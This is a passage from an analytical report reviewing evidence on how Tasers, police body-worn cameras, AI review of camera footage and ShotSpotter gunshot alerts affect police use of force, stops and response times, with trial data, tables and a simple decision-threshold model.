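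A more serious problem is how the organizers assigned officers to shifts. The force trained 84 frontline officers and certified 58 to carry a Taser. According to Ariel's slides, these officers were assigned to Taser shifts and only occasionally to the others, which they worked without the weapon. The University of Cambridge quotes Ariel as saying that the Taser was the only difference between the two conditions, but by this account the officers differed too. If those who qualified were already readier to use force, that would raise the carriers' rate and, to a lesser extent, the total. It is harder to explain the 19 percent rise among colleagues this way, since they did not carry the weapon. That rise is probably the trial's most informative result, although some of it may come from incidents where a carrier and a colleague restrained the same person and both reported it.

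Donald also objected that the City of London has fewer than 700 officers, only a small share of them on the front line, and that other forces handle several thousand incidents a day. A small trial gives less precise estimates, but the rise in force among carriers was larger than chance was likely to produce (p < 0.001 in Ariel's slides). Random assignment within one force cannot show whether the result would hold elsewhere. Officers in a business district with a heavy counter-terrorism role may have different encounters from officers in a large industrial city.

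Donald was right that the number of assaults was tiny. If nine assaults fell at random on two equal sets of shifts, a split at least as uneven as six to three would occur about half the time. The counts are consistent with anything from a fall of more than half to a twelvefold rise. In the slides, Ariel nonetheless calls the doubling significant and gives rates of 0.4 and 0.2 assaults per 1,000 incidents, about a fifth of what six and three assaults in 5,981 incidents would imply. In *Less than lethal weapons effect*, the psychologist Arlin James Benjamin (2020) used the published statistics to make a rough estimate of the effect's size, 0.176 standard deviations, which is small, and questioned whether it mattered in practice. The assault figures cannot show whether Tasers provoke attacks or, as the Federation believes, deter them.

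### The weapons effect since 1967

The trial could not observe what suspects were thinking, so the case for provocation rests heavily on earlier experiments. In *Weapons as Aggression-Eliciting Stimuli*, Berkowitz and LePage (1967) gave 100 male students either one or seven electric shocks, supposedly from a partner grading their work. Each student then graded the partner's work by giving shocks. For some students, a shotgun and a revolver lay on the table beside the shock key, and the experimenter said the guns belonged either to the partner or to someone else.

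| Beside the shock key | Average shocks given after receiving 1 | After receiving 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Partner's guns | 2.60 | 6.07 |
| Someone else's guns | 2.20 | 5.67 |
| Nothing | 3.07 | 4.67 |
| Badminton racquets | not tested | 4.60 |

Angry students gave more shocks when guns were present, while the others gave slightly fewer. The groups had only 10 or 15 students each, and among the angry students the difference between seeing someone else's guns and seeing an empty table was not statistically significant. Berkowitz and LePage thought it unlikely that students had guessed what the experimenter wanted and played along, but said one experiment could not rule this out.

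The experiment only loosely resembles a police encounter. Nobody in it was wearing the guns or likely to use them, whereas a suspect who attacks an officer carrying a Taser can expect to be shocked. Berkowitz and LePage also suggested that a gun might make the person holding it more aggressive. So the weapons effect, if real, could act on the officer as easily as on the suspect.

*The Weapons Priming Effect, Pt. 2* (2016) lists three attempts by other researchers, in 1971 and 1972, that failed to repeat the result. It also re-analyzes a 1990 meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier ones. Across the experiments that used only weapons as cues, the average effect on aggressive behavior was 0.05 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.21 to 0.32. The 1990 researchers thought this average combined two opposite effects, in which weapons made unsuspecting people more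 aggressive and restrained those who knew that someone was judging them. If they were right, a person facing a police officer might show restraint.

One field experiment is closer to a street encounter, because the weapon belonged to the person the subjects might confront. In 1975, researchers stopped a pickup truck at a green light and counted how many drivers behind it honked. Some drivers saw a rifle in the truck's rear window and a bumper sticker reading "Vengeance". According to *The Weapons Priming Effect* (2016), the second version of the experiment found more honking among men in newer cars, less among men in older cars and no effect among women. Results that change direction between subgroups are often noise.

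Benjamin and two colleagues pooled 78 studies in a meta-analysis published online in 2017, and reported that weapons increased aggressive thoughts and behavior. Retraction Watch's *After losing two video game-violence papers, co-author's weapons paper is flagged* (2017) reported that another psychologist, Joseph Hilgard, asked for the data and found an error in how the team had combined results. Benjamin's team corrected the paper in 2018. They still found effects on aggressive thoughts and on how hostile other people seemed, but the effect on behavior was no longer conclusive, according to Retraction Watch's *Prominent video game-violence researcher loses another paper to retraction* (2018). Pictures of weapons also had a larger average effect than real weapons, which is hard to explain and is a problem for the theory that a Taser worn on a belt makes people more aggressive.

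Publication bias is also a concern, because journals print positive results more readily than null ones, so the average of published studies tends to be too high. One statistical check for this bias left the 2018 results largely intact, while another suggested a serious problem. In *Weapons Effect Theory*, Benjamin (2021) judged the effect on behavior potentially negligible, leaned toward abandoning the theory, and called for a preregistered repeat of the 1967 experiment. In *Postscript to the Preceding*, Benjamin (2024) added that nearly all the experiments on weapons and aggressive thoughts came from one small circle of researchers, himself included. *The Weapons Effect*, a review chapter, still concludes, however, that merely seeing a weapon, even a toy one, can increase aggression in children and adults.

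The evidence on perception has held up somewhat better. FORRT's *If looks could kill*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists a 2025 study in which observers again judged people to be angrier when they were pictured with everyday objects that could kill. The entry classes the overall outcome as mixed. A suspect might likewise see hostility in an officer with a Taser, but the evidence is weakest on whether he would then act on that impression.

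The City of London Taser trial has less support from earlier research than its publicity suggested. When the trial came out, Ariel said the 1967 experiment had been replicated 78 times, but 78 is the number of studies in the meta-analysis, and many of them did not find the effect. The rise in force may well be real, but provocation is only one possible cause, and emboldened officers would explain the pattern at least as well.

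### Hiding the weapon

Ariel and colleagues recommended better training and keeping Tasers concealed. Hiding the weapon would cost little, and Ariel expected it to work just as well when an officer needed it. Chief Superintendent David Lawes, a co-author of the study, said his force, the City of London Police, was looking into a different holster or wearing the Taser elsewhere on the body. Donald argued that a visible Taser deters violence, and wanted a much larger study across more representative forces before anyone changed the policy.

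No published trial of concealed Tasers appears to have followed, but one could separate the two main explanations. Researchers would randomly assign shifts to visible Tasers, hidden Tasers or none, and have the same officers work all three kinds of shift. If seeing the weapon provokes suspects, force on the hidden-Taser shifts should fall to about the level of shifts without Tasers. If carrying it emboldens officers, force should stay high, because the officers still know that they have it.

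The closest experiment so far was a six-month trial of police body cameras in Miami Beach, described in Ariel's *Behind the Yellow Sticker*. Randomly chosen units wore cameras with conspicuous yellow stickers, while other units wore ordinary ones. According to the trade publication Police1, the results challenge the common assumption that making cameras more visible further reduces force. The trial provides little direct evidence about Tasers, since a camera is not a weapon, but it shows that researchers can vary how visible a device is without changing what it does.

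### Which AI tools could provoke people

A tool can directly provoke only people who notice it. A police robot at the door, a drone hovering over a crowd or a loudspeaker announcing that cameras are scanning faces could all provoke people. But people might see an unarmed drone as surveillance rather than a threat, and leave or cover their faces instead of fighting. The City of London result is a reason to test such tools before assuming they will calm people.

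An AI output that only operators see cannot provoke the people it concerns, though they may react to what the operator does next. Examples include a score beside a post on a moderator's screen, a gunshot alert that only a dispatcher sees, and a target list inside a military headquarters. These tools could still embolden operators, because operators know about them. Face recognition can be visible or hidden, depending on whether the police announce it or run it unseen on an ordinary camera feed.

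## When the tool records the operator: body-worn camera trials

A body-worn camera is a video recorder that an officer clips to the uniform. It lets other people see later what happened, but it gives the officer no new way to use force and no new information about the person they are facing. Police departments bought cameras on the theory that officers would use less unjustified force if a supervisor or a court might watch the footage, and that suspects would also behave better on camera. A similar idea underlies rules that require officers to report each time they point a gun.

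Footage can also protect officers who use force lawfully from unfounded complaints, which without video may come down to one person's word against another's. In *The Benefits of Body-Worn Cameras* (2017), Braga, Coldren and colleagues interviewed Las Vegas officers who liked this protection but worried that supervisors would use the videos to catch policy breaches. Officers with less to fear from complaints might act in cases where they would once have held back.

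The threshold formula shows how these effects can cancel out. With B = 4, C = 6 and k = 2, an officer acts when at least 80 percent sure. If the camera adds an expected punishment of 5 for wrongful force, C rises to 11 and the threshold to 0.87. If it instead halves k, because the officer worries less about unfounded complaints, the threshold falls to 0.7. If it does both, the threshold stays at 0.8. A trial would then find no effect on force, even though the camera had changed the officer's incentives in two ways.

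### From Rialto to ten trials

Much of the early enthusiasm for body-worn cameras came from a trial in Rialto, a Californian city with 54 frontline officers. Over a year, researchers randomly assigned nearly 1,000 shifts to be worked with or without cameras. According to the summary in *Increases in police use of force in the presence of body-worn cameras* (Ariel, Sutherland and colleagues, 2016), officers used force about half as often on camera shifts. Complaints fell by about 90 percent, but that figure compares the trial year with the year before, so something other than cameras could have caused part of the drop. A trial in Orlando, which gave cameras to 46 of 89 officers, also found less force and fewer serious complaints.

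*Wearing body cameras increases assaults against officers* (Ariel, Sutherland and colleagues, 2016) then combined ten trials from eight police forces, with 2,122 officers and 4,915 shifts. Under the protocol, officers on camera shifts had to record every encounter and tell people that they were recording. Officers used force 785 times on camera shifts and 761 times on the others. The average effect, measured per 1,000 arrests, was d = 0.021, or about a fiftieth of a standard deviation, with a confidence interval from −0.089 to 0.130. The results varied between sites more than chance would easily explain.

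Assaults on officers were 15 percent higher on camera shifts, at about 25 per 1,000 arrests compared with 22 on shifts without cameras (d = 0.176). Ariel and colleagues suggest that officers on camera may be less assertive and therefore more vulnerable, or may report more of the assaults they suffer. The result depends heavily on the two smallest sites, which recorded eight assaults between them, seven on camera shifts. Without those sites, the estimate drops to 0.051 and is no longer statistically significant.

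### When officers choose what to record

Officers at many of the sites didn't follow the protocol. In their second paper, Ariel and colleagues sorted the ten sites by whether officers had recorded as instructed. The counts below are sums of the figures for each site, while the reported effects are rates per arrest.

| Recording at the site | Uses of force, camera shifts | Uses of force, other shifts | Reported effect |
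|---|---|---|---|
| As instructed (3 sites) | 76 | 140 | 37% lower |
| Officers chose when to record on camera shifts (3 sites) | 123 | 72 | 71% higher |
| Protocol broke down on all shifts (4 sites) | 586 | 549 | None |

Ariel and colleagues concluded that cameras reduce force when officers can't choose when to record. They speculated that officers with a choice turn the camera on once an encounter is getting heated, and that this makes the suspect more aggressive.

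The protection footage gives officers could also explain the rise. An officer who controls the record button can film only the encounters that would vindicate them. In the example above, this would halve k without adding any punishment for wrongful force, so the threshold would fall to 0.7 and the officer would act more often.

Both explanations assume that discretion caused the difference between sites, which the trials did not test. Each site randomly assigned cameras to shifts, so the rise of 71 percent is good evidence that recorded force went up with cameras at those three sites. But nobody randomly chose which police forces would follow the protocol. A police force that makes its officers record every encounter probably also supervises them more closely in other ways, and its officers may respond to a camera differently for that reason. To test discretion, researchers would have to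 randomly assign some officers to record every encounter and others to record when they liked.

The group that followed instructions is also less varied than it looks, because two of its three sites appear to be parts of one trial in Birmingham, England. The published data don't name the sites, but these two had a combined 56 uses of force on camera shifts and 106 on other shifts. Henstock and Ariel's *Testing the Effects of Police Body-Born Cameras on Use of Force* reports exactly the same numbers for Birmingham South, and the officer-hours match too. The third site had 20 uses of force on camera shifts and 34 on other shifts. If cameras had no effect there, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 8 percent of the time.

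A randomized trial in Phoenix offers some support for the idea that selective recording is associated with more force. Incidents in which officers had cameras and switched them on were more likely to involve force and arrests, and less likely to lead to complaints, according to CrimeSolutions, a US Department of Justice database of program evaluations. However, officers tend to switch cameras on in serious incidents. In an earlier Phoenix pilot, they did so in 39 percent of violent incidents but only 6.5 percent of traffic offenses. The researchers used the random assignment to adjust for this, but the adjustment assumes that wearing a camera has no effect until the officer turns it on.

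Volunteers also behaved differently from other officers. Researchers picked 144 Phoenix officers at random and asked them to wear a camera, but only 47 agreed. Incidents in which these volunteers switched their cameras on were more likely than the comparison group's incidents to be officer-initiated and to end in an arrest, but no more likely to involve force. A department that starts with volunteers may therefore learn little about how the rest of its officers will respond.

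### Washington and Las Vegas

*A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras* (Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock) reports the largest trial, which followed 2,224 officers in Washington, DC, for at least seven months. The trial assigned cameras to officers rather than to shifts, so nobody alternated between wearing one and not. The best estimate is that cameras added 74 uses of force per 1,000 officers per year, but with a standard error of 87, the data are consistent with anything from a fall of about 100 to a rise of about 245. Complaints and disorderly-conduct arrests also did not change significantly.

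This is hard to reconcile with the discretion explanation, because officers in Washington recorded diligently. Department policy told them to start filming as soon as a call came in, and those with cameras uploaded about 665 videos a year each, compared with 14 for those without. If diligent recording were enough to reduce force, force should have fallen in Washington. Yokum and colleagues considered whether filming by bystanders' phones and street cameras had already had any effect that body cameras could have. They looked separately at force used at night, when fewer people are filming, and found no effect of body cameras then either.

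In Las Vegas, cameras did reduce force, even though officers recorded less consistently. In a trial of more than 400 officers by Braga and colleagues, those with cameras had significantly fewer force reports and complaints. Officers at first switched their cameras on only about half the time when policy required it, though this rose to 75 percent or more during the study. Lewis, Drew and Ramirez report in *Do Body-Worn Cameras Actually Reduce Police Use of Force?* that the participants were volunteers, so they may have been unusually open to being filmed. The results from the two cities suggest that control of the record button is at most part of the explanation.

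The Las Vegas officers with cameras also made more arrests and issued more citations, so by this report's definition they intervened more often, though with less force. The camera may have made leniency riskier, because a ticket is easier to defend than a video of an officer letting a driver off with a warning. This explanation fits the officers' worry that supervisors would catch breaches of policy, but the trial did not test it.

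Other cities don't show a consistent pattern. In a study of 100 officers in Mesa, Arizona, those with cameras wrote more citations and started more encounters, but made fewer arrests and stop-and-searches. In Phoenix, active cameras were associated with more arrests but fewer officer-initiated encounters. CrimeSolutions' *Body-worn Cameras* page rates police video in Australia as effective at increasing field interviews. Officers on camera may favor whichever intervention their department finds easiest to justify.

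Extra arrests can also distort the results on force, much as extra Taser incidents can lower the injury rate per incident. If the added arrests are peaceful, force per arrest falls even though the total amount of force is unchanged. The ten-trial study measured force per arrest, so it could have this problem. Yokum and colleagues avoided it by counting uses of force per officer.

### More handcuffs in Birmingham

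The Birmingham trial shows how much can depend on what counts as force. Henstock and Ariel assigned 430 shifts over six months in 2014 to have cameras or not, with 46 officers taking part. Custody officers, who book arrested people into the police station, spoke to the suspect and the arresting officer and then recorded what force the officer had used. They separated compliant handcuffing, where the person does not resist, from forcible handcuffing. Subtracting one set of published totals from the other gives this breakdown:

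| Most forceful action recorded | Camera shifts | Other shifts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89 (33%) | 96 (30%) |
| Compliant handcuffing | 125 (46%) | 118 (37%) |
| Anything more forceful | 56 (21%) | 106 (33%) |
| All arrests | 270 | 320 |

If compliant handcuffing counts as force, officers used force in 67 percent of arrests with cameras and 70 percent without, a difference that chance could easily explain. If it doesn't count, the odds of force were 48 percent lower with cameras, a statistically significant difference. That figure makes the effect sound larger than it was, since the share of arrests with such force fell by a little over a third, from 33 to 21 percent. Nearly all of the drop came from restraint by hand and forcible handcuffing. Officers used batons, sprays, Tasers and dogs too rarely for the trial to show much about how cameras affected their use.

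The odds of compliant handcuffing rose by about 40 percent (p = 0.079). Henstock and Ariel suggest that cameras may have made some suspects hostile, so officers handcuffed them early as a precaution. They also suggest that officers may have recorded routine handcuffing more faithfully, or followed the rules more strictly because they were on camera.

In the table, the share of arrests without any recorded force barely changed, while forceful arrests became less common and compliant handcuffing more common. Another possibility is that some suspects who would otherwise have struggled let officers handcuff them, in which case much of the extra compliant handcuffing replaced harsher force. Part of the shift could also come from how officers described arrests, because an officer without video can more easily say that a suspect resisted.

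### When better records look like more force

Suppose officers without cameras use force 100 times and report 60 of those cases. With cameras, they use force 80 times but report 72, because they know someone could check the footage. Recorded force rises by 20 percent even though actual force falls by 20 percent. Fuller reporting may explain part of the increase at sites where officers chose when to record, and perhaps part of the rise in force in the City of London Taser trial.

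*Monitoring Technology* (Barbosa, Fetzer and colleagues, 2021) describes a trial in Brazil that measured both reporting and force. The researchers worked with the Military Police of Santa Catarina, the state's ordinary patrol force despite the name. For about three months, 150 officers wore cameras and 295 did not, except on two randomly chosen days a week, when no officers wore them. The researchers compared dispatches where at least one officer had a camera with dispatches where none did.

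Officers wrote more complete reports when a camera was present, and reports of domestic violence rose by 69 percent. Yet recorded force fell by 61 percent. Fuller reporting should have pushed the force figures up, so the true fall was probably at least as large. The effect was greatest in calls police had classed as low-risk before arriving, which suggests cameras stopped minor encounters from escalating. It was also stronger when a junior officer wore the camera. Barbosa and colleagues think this shows cameras mainly changed police behavior, because citizens could see the camera equally well whoever wore it.

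Barbosa and colleagues argue that earlier trials missed such effects because officers without cameras often worked beside officers who had them. When they reanalyzed their own data by officer or by shift, the effect shrank. They are probably right, but this can't explain the Washington result. A third of calls in Washington involved only officers with cameras, a third only officers without, and a third both. Officers without cameras therefore worked alongside a camera on roughly half their calls. If any camera at the scene cut force by 60 percent, those officers would use about 30 percent less force than before. Officers with cameras would still use 43 percent less than officers without them, a difference that a trial that large should have detected. Yokum and colleagues also found no change in either group's use of force after the cameras arrived.

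The results may differ because Washington officers had less unnecessary force to cut. Within Santa Catarina, cameras reduced force most in areas where officers had used more of it beforehand.

### What the reviews found

*Body‐worn cameras' effects on police officers and citizen behavior*, a systematic review of 30 studies, found no significant average effect on force, and the results differed widely between studies. Complaints fell by an average of 16.6 percent (p = 0.042) across the 22 studies that measured them. A fall in complaints is poor evidence that officers treated people better, because people may instead have dropped weak complaints once they learned that there was video.

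Some effects may also fade. In Spokane, Washington, force and complaints were lower six months after cameras arrived but not after a year, according to Lewis and colleagues. The Brazilian trial ran for about three months, which is too short to show whether its large effect would have lasted once cameras became routine.

Outside policing, cameras may mainly change how the public behaves. *What evidence supports the use of Body Worn Cameras*, a review of 52 studies across public services, describes a randomized trial at English railway stations in which staff with cameras had 47 percent lower odds of being assaulted. Station staff have much less reason than police officers to grab or restrain people, so fewer of their encounters turn into fights that a camera could make worse.

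### Software that watches the footage

A camera can deter misconduct only if officers think someone may watch the recording. The criminologist Michael White explains in Arnold Ventures' *Can AI Improve the Use of Police Body Worn Cameras?* that departments can review very little of their footage, often less than 5 percent. The expected punishment for misconduct is the chance that someone notices it multiplied by the penalty. If the penalty is 20 and supervisors watch a random 5 percent of encounters, the expected punishment is 1. Software that examined everything and missed nothing would raise it to 20. The real increase is smaller for serious force, which often leads to a review anyway, than for everyday rudeness that nobody reports.

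Truleo sells software that reviews all of a department's footage and scores how professionally officers behave. *Improving police behavior through artificial intelligence* (2026), by Adams, McLean and Alpert, tested this kind of review in two preregistered randomized trials. Substandard conduct became significantly less common in one department, which was under a court-supervised reform agreement, and highly professional encounters became more common in the other, which had no outside oversight. NHPR's *Human reviewers can't keep up with police bodycam videos* (2024) identifies the agencies as the police in Aurora, Colorado, and the sheriff's office in Richland County, South Carolina.

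The Denver Post's *Aurora police ended AI review of body cameras* reports that incidents of profanity, insults, threats and other inappropriate language fell by 57 percent among 220 Aurora officers over six months. By the time the results came out, the city had let its one-year, $250,000 contract lapse. The results cover only how officers speak, and an officer might swear less while stopping and searching just as many people.

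White's team measured interventions directly in *AI, body‐worn cameras, and a potential civilizing effect for officers*, a six-month trial in Apache Junction and Casa Grande, Arizona, that randomly assigned officers to AI review or none. Force fell significantly in Apache Junction and in some analyses that combined the two departments. But the trial tested many outcomes, so a few were likely to look significant by chance, and the combined findings did not consistently remain significant after the team corrected for this. Officers under AI review earned high professionalism ratings somewhat more often, but the difference was not significant. The software produced those ratings, so even a clear improvement could have meant only that officers had learned which phrases score well. *Putting Police Body-Worn Camera Footage to Work*, a civil liberties evaluation of Truleo, calls for independent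 testing of the product's claimed benefits.

Software can also find interventions that officers never recorded. *What Can AI Tell Us About NYPD Street Stops?* (Voigt, Camp and colleagues, 2026) used language models to analyze what people said in footage of thousands of New York Police Department encounters. Reviewers who used the models to choose what to watch could find more than half of the undocumented stops in 25 percent of the footage, according to the University of Michigan's *AI analysis of police body-camera footage raises Constitutional concerns, racial disparities*. Watching a random quarter would find about a quarter of them. The study did not test whether officers make fewer stops when they know about such checks. It does show a department's count of its own stops can be too low, which matters to anyone who uses that count to judge a new tool.

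### Which mistakes a log exposes

Many AI tools log what the software recommended and what the operator did. A log affects the operator's threshold through the mistakes that people find in it and punish. Let a be the expected punishment for acting wrongly and m the expected punishment for failing to act when action was warranted. The operator then acts when

p > (C + a + k) / (B + m + C + a).

With the same invented numbers as before and 1,000 encounters:

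| Expected punishment | Threshold | Interventions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 200 |
| 5 for acting wrongly | 0.87 | 133 |
| 5 for missing a case | 0.53 | 467 |
| 5 for either mistake | 0.65 | 350 |

Punishing both mistakes equally moves the operator's threshold for acting toward one half, so a cautious operator acts more often and a trigger-happy one less often.

Body cameras mostly expose wrongful action, because the people who complain are usually those the officer acted against. Someone who comes to harm because an officer drove past will rarely know there is footage to ask for. A log of AI alerts can do the opposite and mostly expose failures to act. If a guard dismisses an alert and an attack follows, investigators will find the time-stamped dismissal. If the guard acts on the alert and searches an innocent visitor, the visitor may never complain. Such a log could easily make guards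 search more people, even if those who introduced it thought of it as a restraint.

The log's effect on content moderators depends on when managers check it. If managers look only when users appeal, they will mostly find wrongful removals, and moderators will become more cautious about removing posts. If they look only after a harmful post has spread, they will find posts that moderators left up, and moderators will remove more. Managers who check a random sample of all decisions will see both kinds of mistake, including those that nobody complained about.

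The camera trials also suggest that the tool should log decisions automatically, since an operator who can choose what to log may record only the decisions that look good. But automatic logging will probably raise the number of recorded interventions even if operators intervene no more often, just as cameras led officers to write fuller reports. An organization that starts logging the day it introduces an AI tool will not be able to tell that increase from a real one. It can avoid this by running the log for a few months first.

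## When software raises the alarm: gunshot, weapon and face detection

Detection software can cause encounters that would not otherwise have happened. Tasers and body-worn cameras, by contrast, change how an officer handles an encounter, and a flag on a case concerns one the operator is already reviewing. Detection software can therefore increase interventions even if officers are no more willing to act than before.

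The best-studied example is ShotSpotter, a gunshot detection system that SoundThinking has sold to more than 150 cities and police agencies. It uses microphones on buildings and lampposts.

### From a bang to a patrol car

According to Police Chief Magazine's *Research in Brief*, when at least four sensors pick up a loud noise, a classifier estimates whether it was gunfire or something similar, such as fireworks, and locates its source to within 25 meters. A company reviewer then listens to the recording and decides whether to alert the police. Cook and Soliman's *Evaluation of Durham's ShotSpotter Installation* (2024) reports that 93 percent of alerts in Durham, North Carolina, went out within a minute of the first shot.

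*The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (Chicago Office of Inspector General, 2021) describes the remaining steps in that city. The alert appeared on officers' phones and on the screen of a police analyst, who reported it to the emergency dispatch office. A dispatcher opened a numbered event and sent officers, who searched for victims, evidence and suspects.

A gunshot alert gives officers only a time, a place and a number of shots. A resident who calls 911 may be able to describe a gunman or a car, but nobody involved in the alert has seen anything, so the officers have to decide for themselves whether anyone nearby is worth stopping.

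*The Effect of ShotSpotter Technology on Police Response Times* (Topper and Ferrazares, 2023) found that Chicago police responded to about 70 ShotSpotter alerts a day, which took around 75 hours of officers' time. ShotSpotter doubled the number of gunfire reports that required a rapid response.

### More trips, few more confirmed shootings

Mares and Blackburn (2021), in *Acoustic gunshot detection systems*, found that residents' calls about gunfire fell by around 30 percent in St. Louis neighborhoods with sensors, but total police responses to gunfire rose by 80 percent. Violent crime did not fall significantly compared with similar neighborhoods. In 2016 the city switched the system off for about four months to save money, and residents' calls returned to their old level, so the alerts had probably caused the drop.

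The two researchers give slightly different figures in Police Chief Magazine's *The Hidden Costs of Police Technology*. Residents' calls fell from about 3,700 a year to 2,800, but the sensors added 3,400 alerts, so the total rose 67 percent. Officers confirmed a crime in 7.6 percent of calls but only 0.9 percent of alerts. Over a decade, the sensors produced more than 19,000 alerts, and the researchers could tie 13 arrests to an alert alone.

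They also estimate that officers confirmed fewer crimes after the sensors arrived, 243 a year instead of 281. The 281 is 7.6 percent of 3,700, so they appear to have assumed that the calls residents stopped making would have led to confirmed crimes as often as the calls they kept making. That makes the estimate less solid, because residents may well have stopped reporting mainly the distant or doubtful bangs.

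Philadelphia tested a different system, which paired acoustic sensors with street cameras. Ratcliffe, Lattanzio and colleagues (2018), in *A partially randomized field experiment*, compared 17 sites with sensors and 17 without. They had planned to choose between matched sites at random, but technical problems and a miscommunication forced changes at about half of the sites. The sensors increased recorded gunshot incidents by 259 percent. Confirmed incidents rose by an estimated 18 percent, but the data are consistent with anything from a 39 percent fall to a 129 percent rise.

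Durham's one-year pilot shows most clearly what alerts add, because Cook and Soliman separated them from calls about the same incident:

| How police learned of the gunfire | Notifications | Confirmed | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 911 call only | 408 | 113 | 27.7% |
| Alert and 911 call | 214 | 96 | 44.9% |
| Alert only | 825 | 73 | 8.8% |

The alerts raised the number of notifications Durham police received by 133 percent, from the 622 they would have had otherwise, and the number of confirmed shootings by 35 percent, from 209. The 825 alert-only cases led to seven arrests, six connected to the shooting and one to an unrelated traffic matter. By this count, the system added few interventions and most of them seem to have been warranted, but Cook and Soliman did not count people whom officers stopped and let go.

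An unconfirmed alert may still have been a real gunshot. Someone may have fired a revolver, which doesn't eject casings, and left. But false alarms do occur. One sensor in Philadelphia went off when a bird hit a power line and fell dead onto a car.

### Stops after an alert, and stops without one

Chicago's Inspector General examined all 50,176 alerts that police responded to between January 2020 and May 2021. Officers recorded evidence of a gun crime in 4,556 cases, or 9.1 percent of all alerts and 10.9 percent of those with a recorded outcome.

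Only 1,056 alerts, or 2.1 percent, had a matching report of an investigatory stop, in which police briefly detain someone they suspect of a crime. Police stopped 1,740 people after those alerts, or between three and four a day. Officers patted someone down in 825 of the 1,056 cases (78 percent), made an arrest in 244 (23 percent) and recovered a gun in 152 (14 percent).

The true number of stops was higher, because officers did not always enter the alert's event number. A keyword search found another 1,366 stop reports that mentioned the system without a matching event number. The Inspector General's staff read 72 of these reports. In 13, officers were responding to a specific alert, and in 10, they cited the general number of alerts in the area as a reason for the stop or for how they conducted it.

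One of those 10 reports described a man who swore at passing officers and gave them the middle finger. The officers noticed something heavy in the pocket of his hoodie and wrote that the many alerts and gang activity nearby made them think it could be a gun. They patted him down and found no weapon. Only one of the 10 stops led to an arrest.

If the sample is representative, officers wrote this kind of reasoning into roughly 190 of the 1,366 reports. That is a small number for a city of Chicago's size over 17 months, though officers may have had the same thought without writing it down. In the threshold formula, the alerts raised the officers' estimate of p for everyone in the neighborhood. Some increase is reasonable if more people there carry guns. But Chicago had sensors in only 12 of its 22 police districts, so an area could have a reputation for alerts only if the city had chosen to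 install microphones there. An officer who already knew the area was violent may also have counted the same fact twice.

US courts let officers consider an area's crime level, but not rely on it alone to justify a stop. One court has questioned whether a single ShotSpotter alert would be enough for reasonable suspicion, according to *Operational Agency* (2026), a legal paper on responsibility for harm involving AI. Chicago agreed to pay $90,000 to settle a lawsuit alleging that police used alerts as a pretext to stop and search people nearby (WTTW News, *CPD Officers Responded Faster to 911 Calls on South, West Sides*, 2026).

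Durham had no such complaints during its pilot. Its police department told officers not to detain or arrest anyone based on an alert alone. Cook and Soliman think this may partly explain the lack of complaints, although the pilot was also much smaller and shorter than Chicago's program.

### The same rate on more occasions

Piza, a criminologist who led the largest study of ShotSpotter, says in *I studied ShotSpotter in Chicago and Kansas City* (2024) that the technology brought no increase in enforcement compared with 911 calls. This seems to contradict the idea that alerts add interventions. He bases his claim on *Space-Time Association between Gunshot Detection Alerts, Calls for Service, and Police Enforcement* (2024), which found that stops and arrests in Chicago clustered in place and time around alerts and calls to a similar degree.

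The two claims are compatible, because Piza compares a single alert with a single call. Even if police are equally likely to stop someone after either, each alert about gunfire that nobody reported gives them an extra occasion to do so. Piza reports that the number of 911 calls in Chicago did not change after the sensors were installed, so the alerts added to the calls. In St. Louis, where calls fell, some of the alerts replaced calls.

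The study found that the relative effect of alerts and calls was mostly similar across racial groups, and concluded that the technology may not add to existing disparities. But the nonwhite share of the population was about twice as high in the area with sensors as in the rest of Chicago. If an alert is as likely as a call to lead to a stop, extra alerts there will still lead to extra stops, mostly of nonwhite residents. Gun crime was also up to 1.5 times as high there, so part of the racial difference between the areas could reflect where shootings happen.

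The alerts may not have caused all the stops clustered around them. Police already patrol violent blocks heavily and might have stopped some of the same people anyway. Some stops may also have moved from one street to another, because officers who spend 20 minutes on an alert cannot stop anyone elsewhere in that time. The study is evidence that stops increased around alerts, but it does not measure the change in the city's total.

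Officers may also search more thoroughly after an alert. In *The Impact of Gunshot Detection Technology on Gun Violence*, Piza, Mohler and colleagues (2024) found from patrol car location data that Chicago officers parked at the scene after 74 percent of alerts, compared with 61 percent of calls about shots fired. Police recovered more guns in areas with sensors, but they did not solve a larger share of shootings, and the number of shootings did not fall.

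### Fewer officers for other calls

Officers responding to gunshot alerts are unavailable for other calls. In *The Unintended Consequences of Policing Technology*, Topper and Ferrazares (2026) measured the effect in Chicago, where police districts got gunshot sensors at different times between 2017 and 2018. After the sensors arrived, dispatchers took 22 percent longer to send an officer to 911 calls unrelated to gunfire, officers arrived 13 percent later, and the probability of an arrest fell by 9 percent. In their 2023 draft, the delays were largest when few officers were on duty, which is consistent with alerts taking up officers' time.

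So the alerts appear to have displaced some interventions in cases where someone had asked for help. But Chicago opened new district analysis centers at about the same time as it installed the sensors, which weakens the evidence. Cook and Soliman do not endorse the Chicago findings, and in Durham the alerts added only about 2 percent to calls of similar priority. The effects could easily differ between the two cities, since Chicago's system covered about 100 square miles and Durham's covered three.

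Chicago ended its ShotSpotter contract in September 2024, so response times can be compared before and after the system was removed. The UChicago Justice Project's *Chicago After Shotspotter* reports that responses to the most urgent calls, excluding gunfire, became 4.2 minutes faster over the next six months in areas that once had sensors. The sociologist Rob Vargas, who leads the project, told WTTW News that the system had sent officers on "wild goose chases".

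SoundThinking's *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures* replies that responses also became two minutes faster in areas that never had sensors, and that the analysis compares a busy summer with a quiet winter. City Journal's *A Weak Justification for Dropping ShotSpotter* raises the same seasonal objection. Both objections to the 4.2-minute figure are valid. SoundThinking adds that the two sets of neighborhoods are too different to compare, and that the analysis leaves out the gunfire calls the system was meant to speed up.

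The Justice Project also compared the first nine months of 2024 with the same months of 2025, which removes the seasonal problem. Response times fell by 2.36 minutes in areas that had lost sensors and by 1.10 minutes elsewhere. The difference of about a minute and a quarter is in the same direction as Topper and Ferrazares's finding, but the project published no test of whether it could be due to chance, and areas with slow responses had more room to improve.

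SoundThinking cites six studies in which police reached gunfire faster with its system, but other callers could still wait longer. Neither side reports whether police stopped fewer people after the shutdown, which would have been the most direct evidence on whether the alerts had led to more interventions.

### Arriving in expectation of a gun

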